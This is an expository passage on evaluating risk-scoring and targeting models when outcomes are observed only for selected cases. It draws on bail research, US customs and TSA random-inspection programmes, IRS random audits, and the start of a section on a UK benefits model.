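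Ensign and colleagues correct the feedback loop by discarding records in proportion to patrols. If 90% of patrols go to one area, the software ignores 90% of the crimes that officers discover there and 10% of those they discover in the other area. With this change, the simulated urn and PredPol moved to roughly the correct shares. Ensign and colleagues warn that the correction may not work unless officers' discoveries and residents' reports both track true crime, which is a generous assumption. The simulations show that the loop can happen, but they don't measure how far any real police force's patrols had drifted.

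The loop arises because the software counts crimes found instead of crimes found per visit. A customs model that learns from hits per inspection avoids it, because extra inspections of one kind of shipment raise the number of inspections as well as the number of hits. That model can still go wrong because it gets results only for the shipments it selects. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives an example in which a deployed model accepts only one group of applicants, all of whom turn out well, and retraining on their results pushes the model to the most extreme setting available. The new data could not correct this, because the model had rejected everyone who might have been a counterexample. Some agencies therefore set aside a few inspections for cases the model would not have picked.

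### Contraction

Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a remedy called contraction, which relies on some decision-makers leaving far fewer outcomes unrecorded than others. It only works in an office that assigns cases to officers more or less by chance, so that every officer gets the same mixture.

1. Find the officer who inspects the largest share of the cases assigned to them. Say this officer opens 300 of every 1,000 shipments and finds 75 violations.
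2. Take those 300 shipments, for which the truth is known, and rank them by the model's score.
3. Drop the lowest-scoring ones until the number left matches the inspection rate to be tested, say 100 per 1,000.
4. Count the violations among the remaining 100, and compare them with the count for a colleague who opens 100 per 1,000 on judgment alone.

If the model's shortlist of 100 from the busiest officer's inspections contains 50 violations and the colleague found 40, the officer and the model together did better than the colleague alone.

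Kleinberg and colleagues studied New York bail cases from 2008 to 2013, where the judge who hears a case depends mostly on who is working in the courtroom that day. They sorted judges into fifths by leniency. The most lenient fifth released 82.9% of defendants. The next fifth released 6.6 percentage points fewer and had 9.9% fewer defendants fail to appear in court. If the model had chosen the same number of additional people to jail from those the most lenient judges released, highest predicted risk first, failures to appear would have fallen by 20.1%. Or the model could have matched the stricter judges' 9.9% reduction by jailing 2.8 points more defendants instead of 6.6.

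The combined result could also look good because the lenient judges were unusually good at spotting bad risks, rather than because of the model. Kleinberg and colleagues checked this by training a model on the people lenient judges released and using it to predict outcomes for the people stricter judges released. If the lenient judges had this skill, they would have released safer people than the files suggested, and the model would have underestimated risk among the stricter judges' releases, but its predictions were about right.

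Contraction has a narrower use in customs than in bail. An officer had already chosen to open every shipment on the shortlist, so the test measures the officer and the model together. A model working alone might open the 100 shipments with the highest scores, including many that the officer passed over and whose contents were never recorded. The test also can't evaluate a model at an inspection rate above that of the officer who opens the largest share of shipments. That limit is high in bail, at 82.9% of cases, but if the highest rate among customs officers is 8%, contraction can't evaluate any model at 10%. At an office like the American targeting units, where officers see the score before they decide, contraction compares the software with people who were already using it.

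*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) calls contraction a heuristic and reports that Bertsimas and Fazel-Zarandi later extended it to immigration detention. Contraction also needs a lot of data because it uses only one officer's cases. If violations are rare, that officer's shortlist may contain only a few.

### The last case inspected

Random assignment also allows a comparison useful to any agency considering more inspections. Suppose three officers receive the same mix of shipments and differ only in how readily they open them.

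| Officer | Inspections per 1,000 shipments | Hits | Average hit rate | Hit rate of the extra 100 inspections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 40 | 40% | |
| B | 200 | 60 | 30% | 20% |
| C | 300 | 75 | 25% | 15% |

Officer C's average hit rate is 25%. But C opened 100 more shipments than B and found only 15 more violations, so C's extra inspections had a hit rate of 15%. Economists call this the marginal hit rate. It is lower than the average whenever officers open the most suspicious cases first, as in the lie-detector example.

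Suppose the whole office works like B, and its director asks for money to inspect 50% more shipments. The director points to the 30% hit rate and promises 30 more violations per 1,000 shipments. C's results suggest the extra inspections would find 15 and delay 85 honest importers, rather than the 70 implied by the director's estimate. The request may still be worth granting at half the promised return.

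Comparing average hit rates can also lead an agency to send inspectors to the wrong port. If one port has an average hit rate of 30% and a marginal rate of 5%, and another has 12% and 10%, moving 1,000 inspections from the first port to the second misses 50 violations and finds 100 others, but an agency comparing the averages would move inspections to the first port.

The comparison between officers fails if they differ in skill as well as in readiness to inspect. If C is worse than B at spotting odd shipments, C's extra 100 inspections include some that B would have known to skip, and 15% is too low a forecast for an expansion run by officers like B. Decision-makers can pick their extra cases badly, as judges did in the New York data. Kleinberg and colleagues calculated that the second-most-lenient judges could have drawn all their additional jailings from the riskiest 12% of defendants.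 Only 33.2% of those jailings came from that group, and the rest were people with lower scores whom the judges jailed ahead of riskier ones. A marginal hit rate therefore describes the next cases that these officers would choose, and a better ranking of the same cases could produce more hits.

### Extrapolating to an officer who inspects everything

Economists have extended the same design to estimate the base rate. If an officer opened every shipment, that officer's hit rate would be the base rate for the whole office, because officers receive shipments by chance. Since no officer does this, analysts can plot the real officers' results against their inspection rates and extend the curve to 100%. The officer's identity serves as an instrument, meaning that it affects which shipments get inspected but is otherwise unrelated to whether they are violations.

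In New York, the curve has to be extended only from judges who release 83% of defendants to a hypothetical judge who releases everyone. For officers A, B and C, it has to be extended from 30% of shipments to 100%, and the estimated total depends on the shape the analyst assumes. The first 100 extra inspections found 20 violations, and the next 100 found 15. If each further 100 finds five fewer than the last, the total for 1,000 shipments is 90. If each finds three quarters as many as the last, the total is about 114. If the rate stays at 15%, the total is 180. All three curves fit the officers' results exactly, and the true total in the example is 100. If an office's busiest officer opens 8% of shipments, its estimate would depend almost entirely on the assumed shape of the curve.

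### Borrowing the experts' judgment

When nobody has inspected a kind of case, some researchers use experts' opinions in place of the missing outcomes. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova did this with a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where workers decide which calls to investigate. As with inspections, the county learns whether a child ended up in care only if a worker sends someone to look. The records covered 83,311 reports about 47,305 children between 2010 and 2014.

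They first trained a model to predict the workers' decisions, which the files record for every call. Where that model gave a call less than a 5% chance of investigation, they assumed the workers were right not to investigate and labelled the call safe. They then trained the risk model on both the observed outcomes and these assumed labels.

On the real data, the addition did not change overall accuracy, probably because the workers dismissed few calls with that much confidence. It did matter in a partly artificial version of the data, built so that the workers' confident dismissals were always correct. There, the model trained only on real outcomes gave high scores to cases that any worker would have dismissed, and testing it on the labelled cases alone did not reveal the fault.

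The method assumes that experts who agree are correct. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, extended it to offices where only one expert sees each case. They warned that agreement may come from a shared mistake or prejudice, and that the observed data alone can't show why experts agree. If every customs officer waves through a famous importer's containers, the method labels them clean, including any that a smuggler has sent under the importer's name.

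Borrowed labels are therefore better suited to training a model than to grading one. Testing a model against them rewards agreement with the officers, so it can't show an agency whether the model finds anything the officers miss. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026), a study of patients after cardiac arrest, applies ordinary accuracy measures where the outcome is certain and uses experts' guesses where a treatment decision hid what would have happened. Keeping the two separate lets a reader see how much of the model's grade comes from opinion.

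### Bounds

An analyst who doesn't want to guess the missing rate can report the range of answers its possible values allow. In the example of the identical shipments, the only unknown is the share of the 800 unopened shipments that had violations.

| Assumption about the 800 uninspected shipments | True rate for all 1,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 6% to 86% |
| Violations no more common than among the inspected (30% or less) | 6% to 30% |
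| At most half as common (15% or less) | 6% to 18% |
| Between a tenth and a third as common (3% to 10%) | 8.4% to 14% |

The second kind of shipment, with a known rate of 15%, is certain to be the better target only under the last assumption. An analyst can also ask how strong the assumption must be before the ranking changes. The first kind is the better target only if more than 11.25% of its uninspected shipments are violations, which is 37.5% of the rate among the inspected ones. The office can then debate whether its officers choose shipments well enough to keep the uninspected rate below that threshold, which is a more concrete question than whether the model works.

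Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy developed this approach in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022). The analyst limits how far unselected cases may differ from selected ones with the same recorded features, and the method returns a range for the model's predictions, error rates and other measures. The limit can come from a related outcome that the agency does observe, or from the assignment of cases to strict and lenient examiners. In lending records from a large Australian financial institution, varying the limit substantially changed both the predicted credit risks and the fairness comparison between income groups. Later work hasn't removed the need for a limit. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains exact answers only by assuming that the decision-maker used no relevant information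 beyond the file and that every kind of case had some chance of selection.

The cases on which the model and the officers disagree often make the range wide. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes encountering this problem at a company that made very small loans. Repayment records showed who was right when the software would have refused a loan that an officer had approved. But there were no such records when the software would have approved a loan that an officer had refused, because the loan was never made.

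Suppose officers at the customs office with the staff for 50,000 inspections found 1,500 violations last year, a hit rate of 3%. A vendor runs its model on last year's declarations, and it also picks 50,000 shipments. Officers had inspected 20,000 of those and found 1,000 violations, so the vendor reports a hit rate of 5%, against the officers' 3%. Both figures are accurate, but the 5% covers only shipments that both the officers and the model chose. The office has no results for the model's other 30,000 picks, so the hit rate for all 50,000 could be anywhere from 2%, if none of those had violations, to 62%, if all did.

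Bail data allow a more useful estimate, even under a worst-case assumption. Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that release decisions based on their model's scores could cut failures to appear by 24.7% without jailing more people. They then assumed that every defendant jailed by the most lenient judges would have failed to appear if released. Under that assumption, the estimated cut was about 14%, or 58.3% of the original gain. Much of the gain remained because most of it came from jailing risky people whom judges had released, and whose outcomes were therefore known.

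An agency can do better by running a trial. D'Amour's article explains a framework by Ben-Michael and colleagues for comparing officers who have a model's advice with officers who don't. Suppose an agency randomly assigns 20,000 shipments to two teams. The team with advice finds 150 violations and the team without it finds 120. Random assignment should give both teams about the same number of violations to find, so the first team also missed about 30 fewer, even though the total is unknown. The agency can therefore compare the teams without guessing what was in the uninspected shipments. This assumes that a shipment's contents don't depend on who decides whether to open it, and that one team's inspections don't affect the other team's cases.

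The trial doesn't directly measure how the model would do working alone, but it narrows the range of possible results. Suppose the model would have flagged 1,000 of each team's shipments. The cautious team opened 300 of its flagged shipments and found 150 violations. The busier team opened 500 of its own and found 100 violations and 400 clean shipments. The two sets of 1,000 should be alike apart from chance, so each contains between 150 and 600 violations. The busier team's records alone would have given a range of 100 to 600. D'Amour notes that contraction's original comparison relies only on the busiest team's records, and that the combined range can't be narrowed without further assumptions about how the teams decide.

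Closing the remaining gap requires opening more shipments, and some are more worth opening than others. *Hidden Tails* (2026) studies how to certify limits on the worst losses when some outcomes are missing. It measures how much uncertainty observing each missing outcome would remove, and shows that the best use of a budget for certifying these limits is to observe outcomes in order of uncertainty removed per unit of cost. For the customs office, the shipments most worth opening are among the 30,000 that the model picked but officers did not open. If the office had opened 1,000 of those at random and found 33 violations, it could have estimated the model's hit rate at about 4%, plus or minus 0.7 percentage points, instead of knowing only that it was between 2% and 62%.

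## Random inspection at borders and airports

Since the 1990s, American border agencies have run random inspections alongside their targeted ones. Officers pick some travellers or shipments by chance and are supposed to inspect them as thoroughly as the suspicious ones. The violation rate in that sample estimates the base rate, which an agency can use to calculate the lift and recall of its targeting. The calculation is easy, but getting busy officers to choose at random and then search harmless-looking people properly has been much harder.

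### Travellers: COMPEX and INTEX

The US Customs Service began selecting travellers at random for inspection in 1995, under its Compliance Measurement Examination (COMPEX). According to GAO's *Customs and INS* (2001), Customs had extended COMPEX to 20 airports and about 70 land border ports by fiscal 1997. Each port with more than a million passengers a year sampled about 12,000 of them, or 33 a day. Most travellers get a few seconds of questions and a glance at their documents. Those in the sample were supposed to get the intensive inspection that officers otherwise reserve for suspects, including an interview and computer checks.

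Customs used the random inspections to estimate the total number of violations, then compared it with the number its targeted inspections caught. The first two rows below are its estimates for fiscal 2000. The last row follows from the identity recall = lift × share inspected.

| | Airports | Land border ports |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness of targeting relative to random choice (lift) | 15.6 | 12.6 |
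| Share of serious violations caught (recall) | 20.4% | 15.3% |
| Implied share of travellers inspected | 1.3% | 1.2% |

Suppose 100,000 air passengers arrive and 100 of them are carrying something seriously illegal. Officers search about 1,300 people and catch 20 smugglers. Searching the same number of people at random would have caught one or two. The officers choose far better than chance, but 80 smugglers still get through because the officers search so few people. To catch half the smugglers at the same lift over random selection, Customs would have had to inspect 3.2% of passengers, and the lift would probably have fallen as officers worked down to less suspicious people.

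GAO doubted that the estimates were reliable. Its auditors visited Los Angeles airport and the San Ysidro crossing near San Diego in the summer of 2001, and found that travellers did not have an equal chance of selection. At San Ysidro the sampling design left out pedestrians and bus passengers, about a third of the people crossing. At one Los Angeles terminal an inspector watching two lines of passengers said he always picked from the same one. The auditors also saw inspectors at San Ysidro look briefly at a sampled car, apparently without questioning the occupants or running the computer checks.

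The selection faults could have biased the estimates in either direction, because nobody knows whether the people left out were more or less likely to be smuggling. Hurried searches make lift and recall look too high. If inspectors found only half of what the randomly chosen passengers were carrying, the true base rate was twice the measured one, so the airport lift was 7.8 and the recall 10.2%. The implied share of travellers inspected would still be 1.3%, so checking the published figures against each other would not reveal the error.

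Inspectors also can't choose passengers at random for some searches, because federal courts have generally required reasonable suspicion for strip-searches and X-rays. GAO's *U.S. Customs Service* (2000) covers the 102,000 air passengers, out of about 140 million, who underwent personal searches in fiscal 1997 and 1998. Inspectors found contraband on 3% of those they only patted down, 23% of those they strip-searched and 31% of those they sent for an X-ray. Because random inspections leave out the more intrusive searches, they are likely to miss drugs in passengers' stomachs that targeted inspections can find, which again makes targeting look better than it is.

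A good average can also hide poor choices about whom to search. Among US citizens patted down in fiscal 1998, Black women were nine times as likely as white women to be X-rayed, but the X-rays found contraband on them less than half as often. Even if its overall lift was 15, Customs could have done better by changing whom it X-rayed.

The Immigration and Naturalization Service (INS), which checked whether travellers had the right to enter, ran a smaller random inspection programme called INTEX. It began in fiscal 1998 at 20 ports and later covered 22. Large ports were to inspect five random travellers a day, medium ports three and small ports one. Even a large port that completed every inspection would have sampled fewer than 2,000 people a year, and no port completed all of its scheduled inspections. In fiscal 1999 Kennedy airport in New York completed 95% and San Juan, Puerto Rico, 45%.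 At San Ysidro a computer selected which lane to sample and when, but the inspector the auditors watched ignored it. He said he had received no formal training or manual.

INS estimated from INTEX that it had stopped 42.4% of inadmissible travellers at the airports in the programme and 20.3% at the land ports. Its chief statistician said INS could not generalise the results to the whole country because it had not chosen the ports at random. INS had suspended the programme by the end of October 2001 and then ended it, saying it still needed a random inspection programme and hoped to develop one with Customs.

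### Sea cargo

Customs officers score every sea shipment with the Automated Targeting System, and auditors have pressed the agency since 2004 to check those scores against random examinations. In *Homeland Security*, testimony to Congress, the government auditor Stana (2004) gave two reasons: random examinations can catch threats that the model overlooks, and they allow a comparison between the model and other ways of choosing what to examine. The agency already picked extra containers at random through its Supply Chain Stratified Examination programme. Stana reported "methodological problems" with the programme but did not say publicly what they were.

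The same testimony describes two tests that nobody at the agency knew about. In 2002 and 2003, ABC News put depleted uranium in a lead-lined pipe, packed the pipe in a suitcase and shipped it to the United States in a container. Both times officers selected the container for inspection but didn't open it, because the gamma-ray image showed nothing odd. The targeting worked and the inspection failed, but an analyst reading the records would have seen two false positives. Two shipments can't establish an error rate, but they point to a weakness in any baseline built from scans, because even a random sample will miss threats that the scans can't detect.

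By 2006 the agency had a new program of random inspections, the Compliance Measurement Program, and planned to examine 30,000 shipments under it that fiscal year. GAO's *Cargo Container Inspections* (2006) reported that the agency could not compare the results with those of its targeted examinations because it had no system that could combine the two sets of records. A consulting firm had analysed two years of shipment data and worked out how to measure the targeting system against random selection. GAO judged the firm's method good enough to provide a baseline, but warned the agency to interpret the results cautiously.

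The records problem took two more years to fix. In March 2008 the agency added a database of examination findings to the targeting system, and GAO later marked its recommendation on random sampling as implemented after finding the sampling method statistically valid. GAO's 2012 audit shows that the agency had become able to compare random and targeted examinations, but it reports no results from such a comparison.

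The audit did find that the agency had let its other checks lapse. Each quarter, the agency was supposed to calculate how many of the threats found in examinations the system had scored as high risk. After new rules took effect in early 2011, it waited 18 months and then did the calculations for all the quarters at once. It had also set no targets, so officials had no agreed way to tell whether a figure such as 6.3% meant that new rules were needed. The department accepted both criticisms and promised quarterly reviews, with a completion date of September 2013.

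Even perfectly run random inspections would have left much unanswered because the threat is so rare. If 30,000 random examinations find no terrorist weapon, the agency can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1 container in 10,000 holds one. With about 11 million containers arriving each year, as many as about 1,100 could still hold weapons. The agency instead counts stand-in threats, which are presumably more common. If 1 shipment in 1,000 contained one, the sample would turn up about 30, and a system that scored 6.3% of them as high risk would have flagged two. An agency can estimate the base rate from such a sample, but two flagged shipments are too few to evaluate the scores.

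### Import entries and goods in bond

Random checks suit ordinary trade violations better than bombs, because wrong values and wrong duty rates are much more common and leave a trail of documents. The customs agency estimates its lost revenue by reviewing a statistical sample of entry summaries, the documents importers file when goods enter the American market. Reviewers look for underpayments and overpayments, and the agency projects the loss from what they find.

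Treasury OIG's *Revenue Collection* (2026), an audit by the inspector general of the US Treasury, identifies goods that this sample can't include. Importers may move goods across the country "in bond", without paying duty, until the goods enter the market at another port or leave the country. Goods moving in bond must normally reach their destination port within 30 days, and goods for export must leave within another 15. If a lorry-load disappears on the way and ends up in a shop, nobody files an entry summary for it, so it can't appear in the sample. The agency's separate compliance programme for in-bond goods left out overdue shipments, which are the ones most likely to have gone missing.

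The agency's reports originally listed 1,233,554 overdue shipments for fiscal 2020. When the auditors asked how the software identified overdue shipments, staff discovered that it was using an irrelevant date. After they corrected the software, the total fell to 736,848.

| Overdue in-bond shipments, fiscal 2020 | Original software | Corrected software |
|---|---|---|
| Late arriving at the destination port | 516,080 | 0 |
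| Arrived but not exported in time | 717,474 | 736,848 |
| Total | 1,233,554 | 736,848 |

The count dropped from half a million to zero, which Treasury OIG didn't believe. It concluded that the data were too unreliable to estimate the number of overdue shipments or the lost duty. An overdue shipment isn't necessarily a smuggled one, since a carrier may have delivered the goods and failed to report it, but the customs agency may presume that missing goods entered the market illegally until the carrier proves otherwise. As with the pedestrians left out at San Ysidro, random selection covered only part of the traffic, and the agency had no estimate for the rest.

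In June 2026 the agency agreed to correct and document its reports, monitor overdue shipments and assess the revenue at risk. The inspector general also asked it to sample in-bond shipments every year for at least three years. The agency answered that it would decide which methods to adopt based on a wider review of the in-bond system.

### Behaviour detection at airports

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs American airport checkpoints, made the most ambitious comparison with random choice, for its Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques (SPOT) programme. By fiscal 2012 about 3,000 behaviour detection officers worked at 176 airports, and TSA had spent about $900 million on the programme since 2007.

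GAO's *Aviation Security* (2013) describes how pairs of officers watched passengers in the queue and gave them points for signs of stress, fear or deception, using a list of 94 indicators. SPOT was a screening model much like the cargo system, with hand-set weights and cut-offs, but officers scored passengers by eye, usually in under 30 seconds.

1. If a passenger's points passed a threshold, the officers made a SPOT referral, which meant a pat-down, a bag search and a casual conversation. It took 13 minutes on average.
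2. If the passenger earned enough further points during the referral, or the officers found something serious such as a forged document, they called the police.
3. The police could let the passenger go, ask questions, run a criminal records check or make an arrest.

TSA's parent, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), hired a contractor in 2007 to test whether SPOT picked out high-risk passengers, and published the study in April 2011. From December 2009 to October 2010, officers at 43 airports referred 23,265 passengers under SPOT and 71,589 selected at random. A passenger counted as high risk if officers found forged documents or a serious prohibited or illegal item, or if the police made an arrest. SPOT was between 4 and 52 times as likely as random selection to identify a high-risk passenger, depending on the outcome measured. A DHS official told Congress that the figure was nine.

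GAO obtained the data and generally reproduced the results that it rechecked. Its objections concerned how officers had produced the data.

**Unequal starting points before police referral.** Officers called the police at the same point total for everyone, but passengers referred by SPOT arrived at the search with points, while randomly selected passengers started with none. Suppose a referral takes 10 points and a call to the police takes 15 (TSA keeps the real values secret). A SPOT passenger arrives with 10 points, gives a strange answer worth 5, and meets a police officer. A randomly selected passenger gives the same answer and goes to the gate with 5 points. If both have outstanding arrest warrants, only the SPOT passenger gets arrested. The study would credit SPOT with detecting a high-risk passenger, even though both had warrants and the police checked only one. GAO suggested calling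 the police for either group only when officers found a serious prohibited or illegal item.

**Arrests for unrelated matters.** The reasons for arrest fit this explanation. Every randomly selected passenger whom the police arrested had forged documents or a serious prohibited or illegal item. Most of the arrested SPOT passengers had neither. The police held them for outstanding warrants, public drunkenness, disorderly conduct or suspected illegal entry. Some of these offences overlap with the reason for the flag. A drunk passenger, for example, is easy to notice and can be arrested for being drunk. None of the listed reasons has much to do with attacking an aircraft.

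Most of the advantage seems to disappear when arrests are excluded. GAO reports in a footnote that SPOT was only "slightly more likely" than random selection to find forged documents and serious prohibited items. That is hard to reconcile with a minimum advantage of 4 to 1, unless "slightly" refers to the gap in percentage points. If officers found such things on 0.1% of random passengers and 0.4% of SPOT passengers, the ratio would be 4 to 1 but the gap would be 0.3 percentage points. The public version of the audit omits the underlying rates, so readers can't check whether this is what GAO meant.

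The same officers selected and searched both groups, so they knew which passengers were random and may have searched them less carefully. Like the hurried COMPEX searches, this would inflate the measured advantage. If officers found only half of what random passengers were carrying, a measured advantage of 4 would really be 2. DHS had convened a panel of 12 outside researchers and law enforcement professionals to review the study's methods. GAO interviewed eight of them. Four agreed that this could be a weakness, and the other four didn't comment on it. One member suggested having some officers select passengers and others search them. According to the study's training materials, TSA used the same officers for both jobs to maintain normal security. The contractor trained them to treat everyone identically but acknowledged that it couldn't fully control what they did.

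The study began with 24 airports, and after more than seven months TSA added 18 because too few passengers had been randomly selected. Random referrals rose from 2,459 in June 2010 to 20,561 in August. As a result, 61% of the random sample came from July to September, compared with 33% of the SPOT referrals. If summer travellers differ from winter ones, the comparison between the two groups partly reflects the season.

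The monthly counts put a limit on how much this could matter. If SPOT were no better than chance and every high-risk passenger flew outside those three months, it would have looked about 1.7 times as good as chance, because the other months supplied 67% of its referrals and 39% of the random sample. The month that favored SPOT most was May, with 8.2% of SPOT referrals and 2.8% of random ones. Even if every high-risk passenger had flown in May, the false advantage would have been about 2.9-fold. Timing by month therefore can't produce a fourfold advantage alone, though the new airports may also have had different kinds of passengers, and the public counts don't separate the airports.

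The contractor visited 17 of the 43 airports to check that officers were following the random protocol, and made nine of those visits in the last two months of the study. At one airport, officers called out whatever number came to mind, such as "seven", and took the seventh passenger. At another, officers chose passengers themselves, although a coordinator was supposed to do it. Local managers also excluded kinds of passengers they thought it unreasonable to search.

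The excluded groups were potentially lower-risk, so leaving them out should have raised the random sample's hit rate and made SPOT's advantage look smaller. But when officers pick passengers by instinct, the baseline is no longer random, and the direction of the resulting bias is unknown.

The contractor had proposed drawing a sample from 143 airports. TSA instead used the 43 whose local officials decided to take part, and let airport managers decide where and when to collect the random data. The results therefore apply to those 43 airports at most, which matters because officers used SPOT very differently from place to place. When GAO examined 2,199 officers at 49 airports over fiscal years 2011 and 2012, individual rates ranged from 0 to 26 referrals per 160 hours of work, and the airport where an officer worked explained more of the variation than any other factor GAO tested.

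A 2010 study of a similar programme in another country, which GAO also describes, found that security officials followed up passengers chosen for their behaviour more often than passengers chosen at random. The researchers then added a second comparison group, passengers who physically resembled those chosen for their behaviour, and the difference disappeared. They concluded that the original result "was more the result of profiling" than of observing behaviour. The sample was small, and the study measured how often officials decided to follow up, not how often they found anything. Still, it suggests that a screen can outperform random selection by selecting on appearance, even when the behaviour it claims to detect adds nothing.

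### What TSA answered

DHS rejected GAO's recommendation to limit SPOT's funding until TSA had scientific evidence that behaviour could reveal a threat. In a September 2013 letter, DHS argued that the study's limitations were too small to overturn its conclusion, and that the outside panel agreed that SPOT was substantially better than random screening. GAO disputed the claim about the panel. The panel had met for one day and had not seen the data, the list of indicators or the final report, and several members felt this had hampered them. Some had also warned that readers could easily misinterpret the results.

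The two sides also disagreed about the indicators. In a separate part of the study, the contractor had analysed 247,630 SPOT referrals made since 2006 and found that 14 of 41 indicators were associated with high-risk outcomes. GAO reran the analysis on the full set of referrals and found 18 that were, along with 20 that were more common among passengers who turned out not to be high risk, a result the study hadn't reported. DHS said that the auditors' statistical methods had introduced errors. GAO replied that it had first repeated the contractor's own method and had used the larger sample only as an extra step. Both analyses are weak evidence, because TSA's database for those years limited officers to eight behaviours per passenger and had few checks on accuracy.

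DHS had a better argument about the wider research. GAO cited reviews of more than 400 studies, in which people judging from behaviour spotted lies 54% of the time, barely better than chance. DHS replied that SPOT looked for fear and stress, not lies, and that most of the studies involved trivial lies told in laboratories, whereas a passenger on a suicide mission has far more to fear. GAO answered that some of the studies did involve high stakes, such as police interviews with an accused murderer. Neither side could cite a test on real attackers. Even in the validation study, the high-risk passengers were mostly people with forged papers, drugs or warrants.

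The objections don't rule out that SPOT was better than chance. GAO fairly called the comparison inconclusive. SPOT's advantage in finding forged documents and prohibited items is weak evidence of skill because it was slight and the officers who measured it knew which passengers had been selected at random.

Even the highest estimate of SPOT's lift implies that it caught a very small share of the people it was meant to find. Officers at the 49 airports made about 61,000 referrals in fiscal 2011 and 2012, and 365 of them, or 0.6%, ended in an arrest. About 1.3 billion people passed through the checkpoints of all 176 SPOT airports in those two years. If the 49 airports handled only half of them, officers referred fewer than 1 passenger in 10,000. The identity used for COMPEX would then give a recall of about 0.5% for a lift of 52 and 0.04% for a lift of 4. X-ray machines and metal detectors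 may have caught some of the people SPOT missed, but TSA had not measured how SPOT compared with those other layers of screening either.

TSA nevertheless relied on the study in its analysis of the programme's return on investment, completed in December 2012. The analysis used the 2011 results as evidence that the officers were effective, and assumed losses on the scale of one 11 September attack, or $50 billion, every year. A month earlier TSA had listed the measurements it needed to judge the programme. One was the lift, the number of high-risk outcomes per SPOT referral divided by the number per randomly selected passenger. TSA scored its data on that measure zero for validity, reliability and frequency because it wasn't collecting any.

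## Tax, welfare and food-safety screening compared with other ways of selecting cases

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, has a large random sample of thoroughly inspected cases, which the border and airport agencies struggled to get. Every year it picks about 15,000 tax returns at random for its National Research Program, and an auditor goes through each one almost line by line. Its other audits are operational, meaning the IRS selects returns to enforce the rules rather than to measure compliance. It carried out about 780,000 of these on returns for 2014, or roughly one return in 190.

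### Random tax audits

The IRS uses random audits to estimate how much tax goes unpaid and to train one of the models that ranks returns for operational audits. It doesn't train that model on the results of operational audits, so the model avoids the feedback loop that occurred in the simulated patrols in Oakland.

Random audits also let researchers test ways of choosing returns that the IRS has never tried. The researchers treat the randomly audited returns as a stand-in for the whole taxpayer population, have a model select some of them, and look up what the auditor found. This avoids the selective labels problem because an auditor has already examined every return the model could select.

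In *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022), Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, including IRS staff, tested selection methods on random audits from 2006 to 2014. In each simulated year, a method picked 600 returns out of more than 10,000 and received the results a year later. An audit that changed the tax bill by less than $200 counted as finding nothing.

| Selection method | Underpaid tax found | Audits that found nothing | Bias in estimating the average underpayment | Spread of that estimate between runs |
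|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | $12.7m | 53.1% | 1.5% | 14.7% |
| Highest predicted underpayment | $43.6m | 36.5% | 16.4% | 8.8% |
| Weighted lottery, version 1 | $41.5m | 37.6% | 0.4% | 31.0% |
| Weighted lottery, version 2 | $40.5m | 38.3% | 0.6% | 24.5% |

Selecting the cases with the highest model predictions gave a hit rate of 63.5%, against 46.9% for random selection, a lift of only 1.35. But it found 3.4 times as much money, because the model was good at identifying large underpayments. Honest taxpayers have more reason to care about the hit rate, while the treasury has more reason to care about the amount found.

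Neither figure applies directly to the whole country. The research sample doesn't include groups of taxpayers in their true proportions, so 46.9% isn't the share of Americans who underpay. The simulated office also audited about 6% of its returns, while the real one audits about 0.5%, and a stricter cut-off usually raises lift.

The model provided no audit results for the taxpayers it didn't select, and its estimate of the average underpayment among all taxpayers was off by 16.4%. Henderson and colleagues' remedy, the weighted lottery in the table, sorts returns into bins by predicted risk and draws more of them from the riskier bins. Each audit result is then weighted by the inverse of the return's chance of selection. For example, an audited risky return that had a 1 in 2 chance of selection would count as 2 returns, and a safe one that had a 1 in 50 chance would count as 50.

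This removed the bias and still found about 95% of the money, but it made the estimate less precise because a few heavily weighted safe returns can change it substantially. In a typical run, version 1's error in estimating the average was about twice that of a purely random sample.

Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, used 71,878 random audits to examine the IRS's actual audit choices. They estimated that the IRS audits Black taxpayers 2.9 to 4.7 times as often as others. The IRS doesn't record race, so they inferred it from names and neighbourhoods and checked the method against North Carolina voter records. Most of the gap arose among people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to workers on low and middle incomes.

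Operational audits alone can't show whether Black claimants underpay more, because the IRS chose whom to audit. Using random audits, Elzayn and colleagues could rank the same claimants by several rules and simulate auditing the top 1.45%, the actual audit rate for this group.

| Rule for choosing claimants | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited | Audits finding an underpayment | Average underpayment found |
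|---|---|---|---|---|
| The IRS's actual choices | 3.00% | 1.04% | | |
| Highest predicted underpayment from any cause | 0.45% | 1.71% | 90.2% | $10,164 |
| Highest predicted overclaim of credits | 2.84% | 1.09% | 89.1% | $5,952 |
| Highest true underpayment from any cause | 0.74% | 1.63% | 100% | $22,578 |
| Highest true overclaim of credits | 2.31% | 1.23% | 100% | $9,595 |

No agency could use the last two rules, since they require knowing the answer in advance, but they separate the effect of the goal from the effect of bad predictions. The IRS's actual audit rates look much like those of a model designed to find overclaimed credits. Finding such overclaims is the stated purpose of the agency's main programme for these claimants.

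The two usable rules have almost the same hit rate, but one finds 70% more money per audit and reverses the racial gap, differences that an evaluation of hit rates alone would have missed. Overclaimed credits often involve a child whom the taxpayer wasn't entitled to claim, an error that was more common among Black claimants. The largest underpayments came mostly from people hiding business income, who were disproportionately not Black.

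Changing the goal would raise the cost of auditing claimants nearly tenfold, because an audit of a claimant with substantial business income costs the IRS about $370, compared with $23 for other claimants. Elzayn and colleagues calculated that the extra tax found would far exceed the extra cost.

### The Universal Credit advances model

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) pays Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit. New claimants can ask for an advance while they wait for their first payment, and repay it later. DWP paid 1.4 million advances, worth £0.8 billion, in 2024–25. Since 2021 a machine-learning model has scored the requests and sent the riskiest to an official, who approves or declines them.

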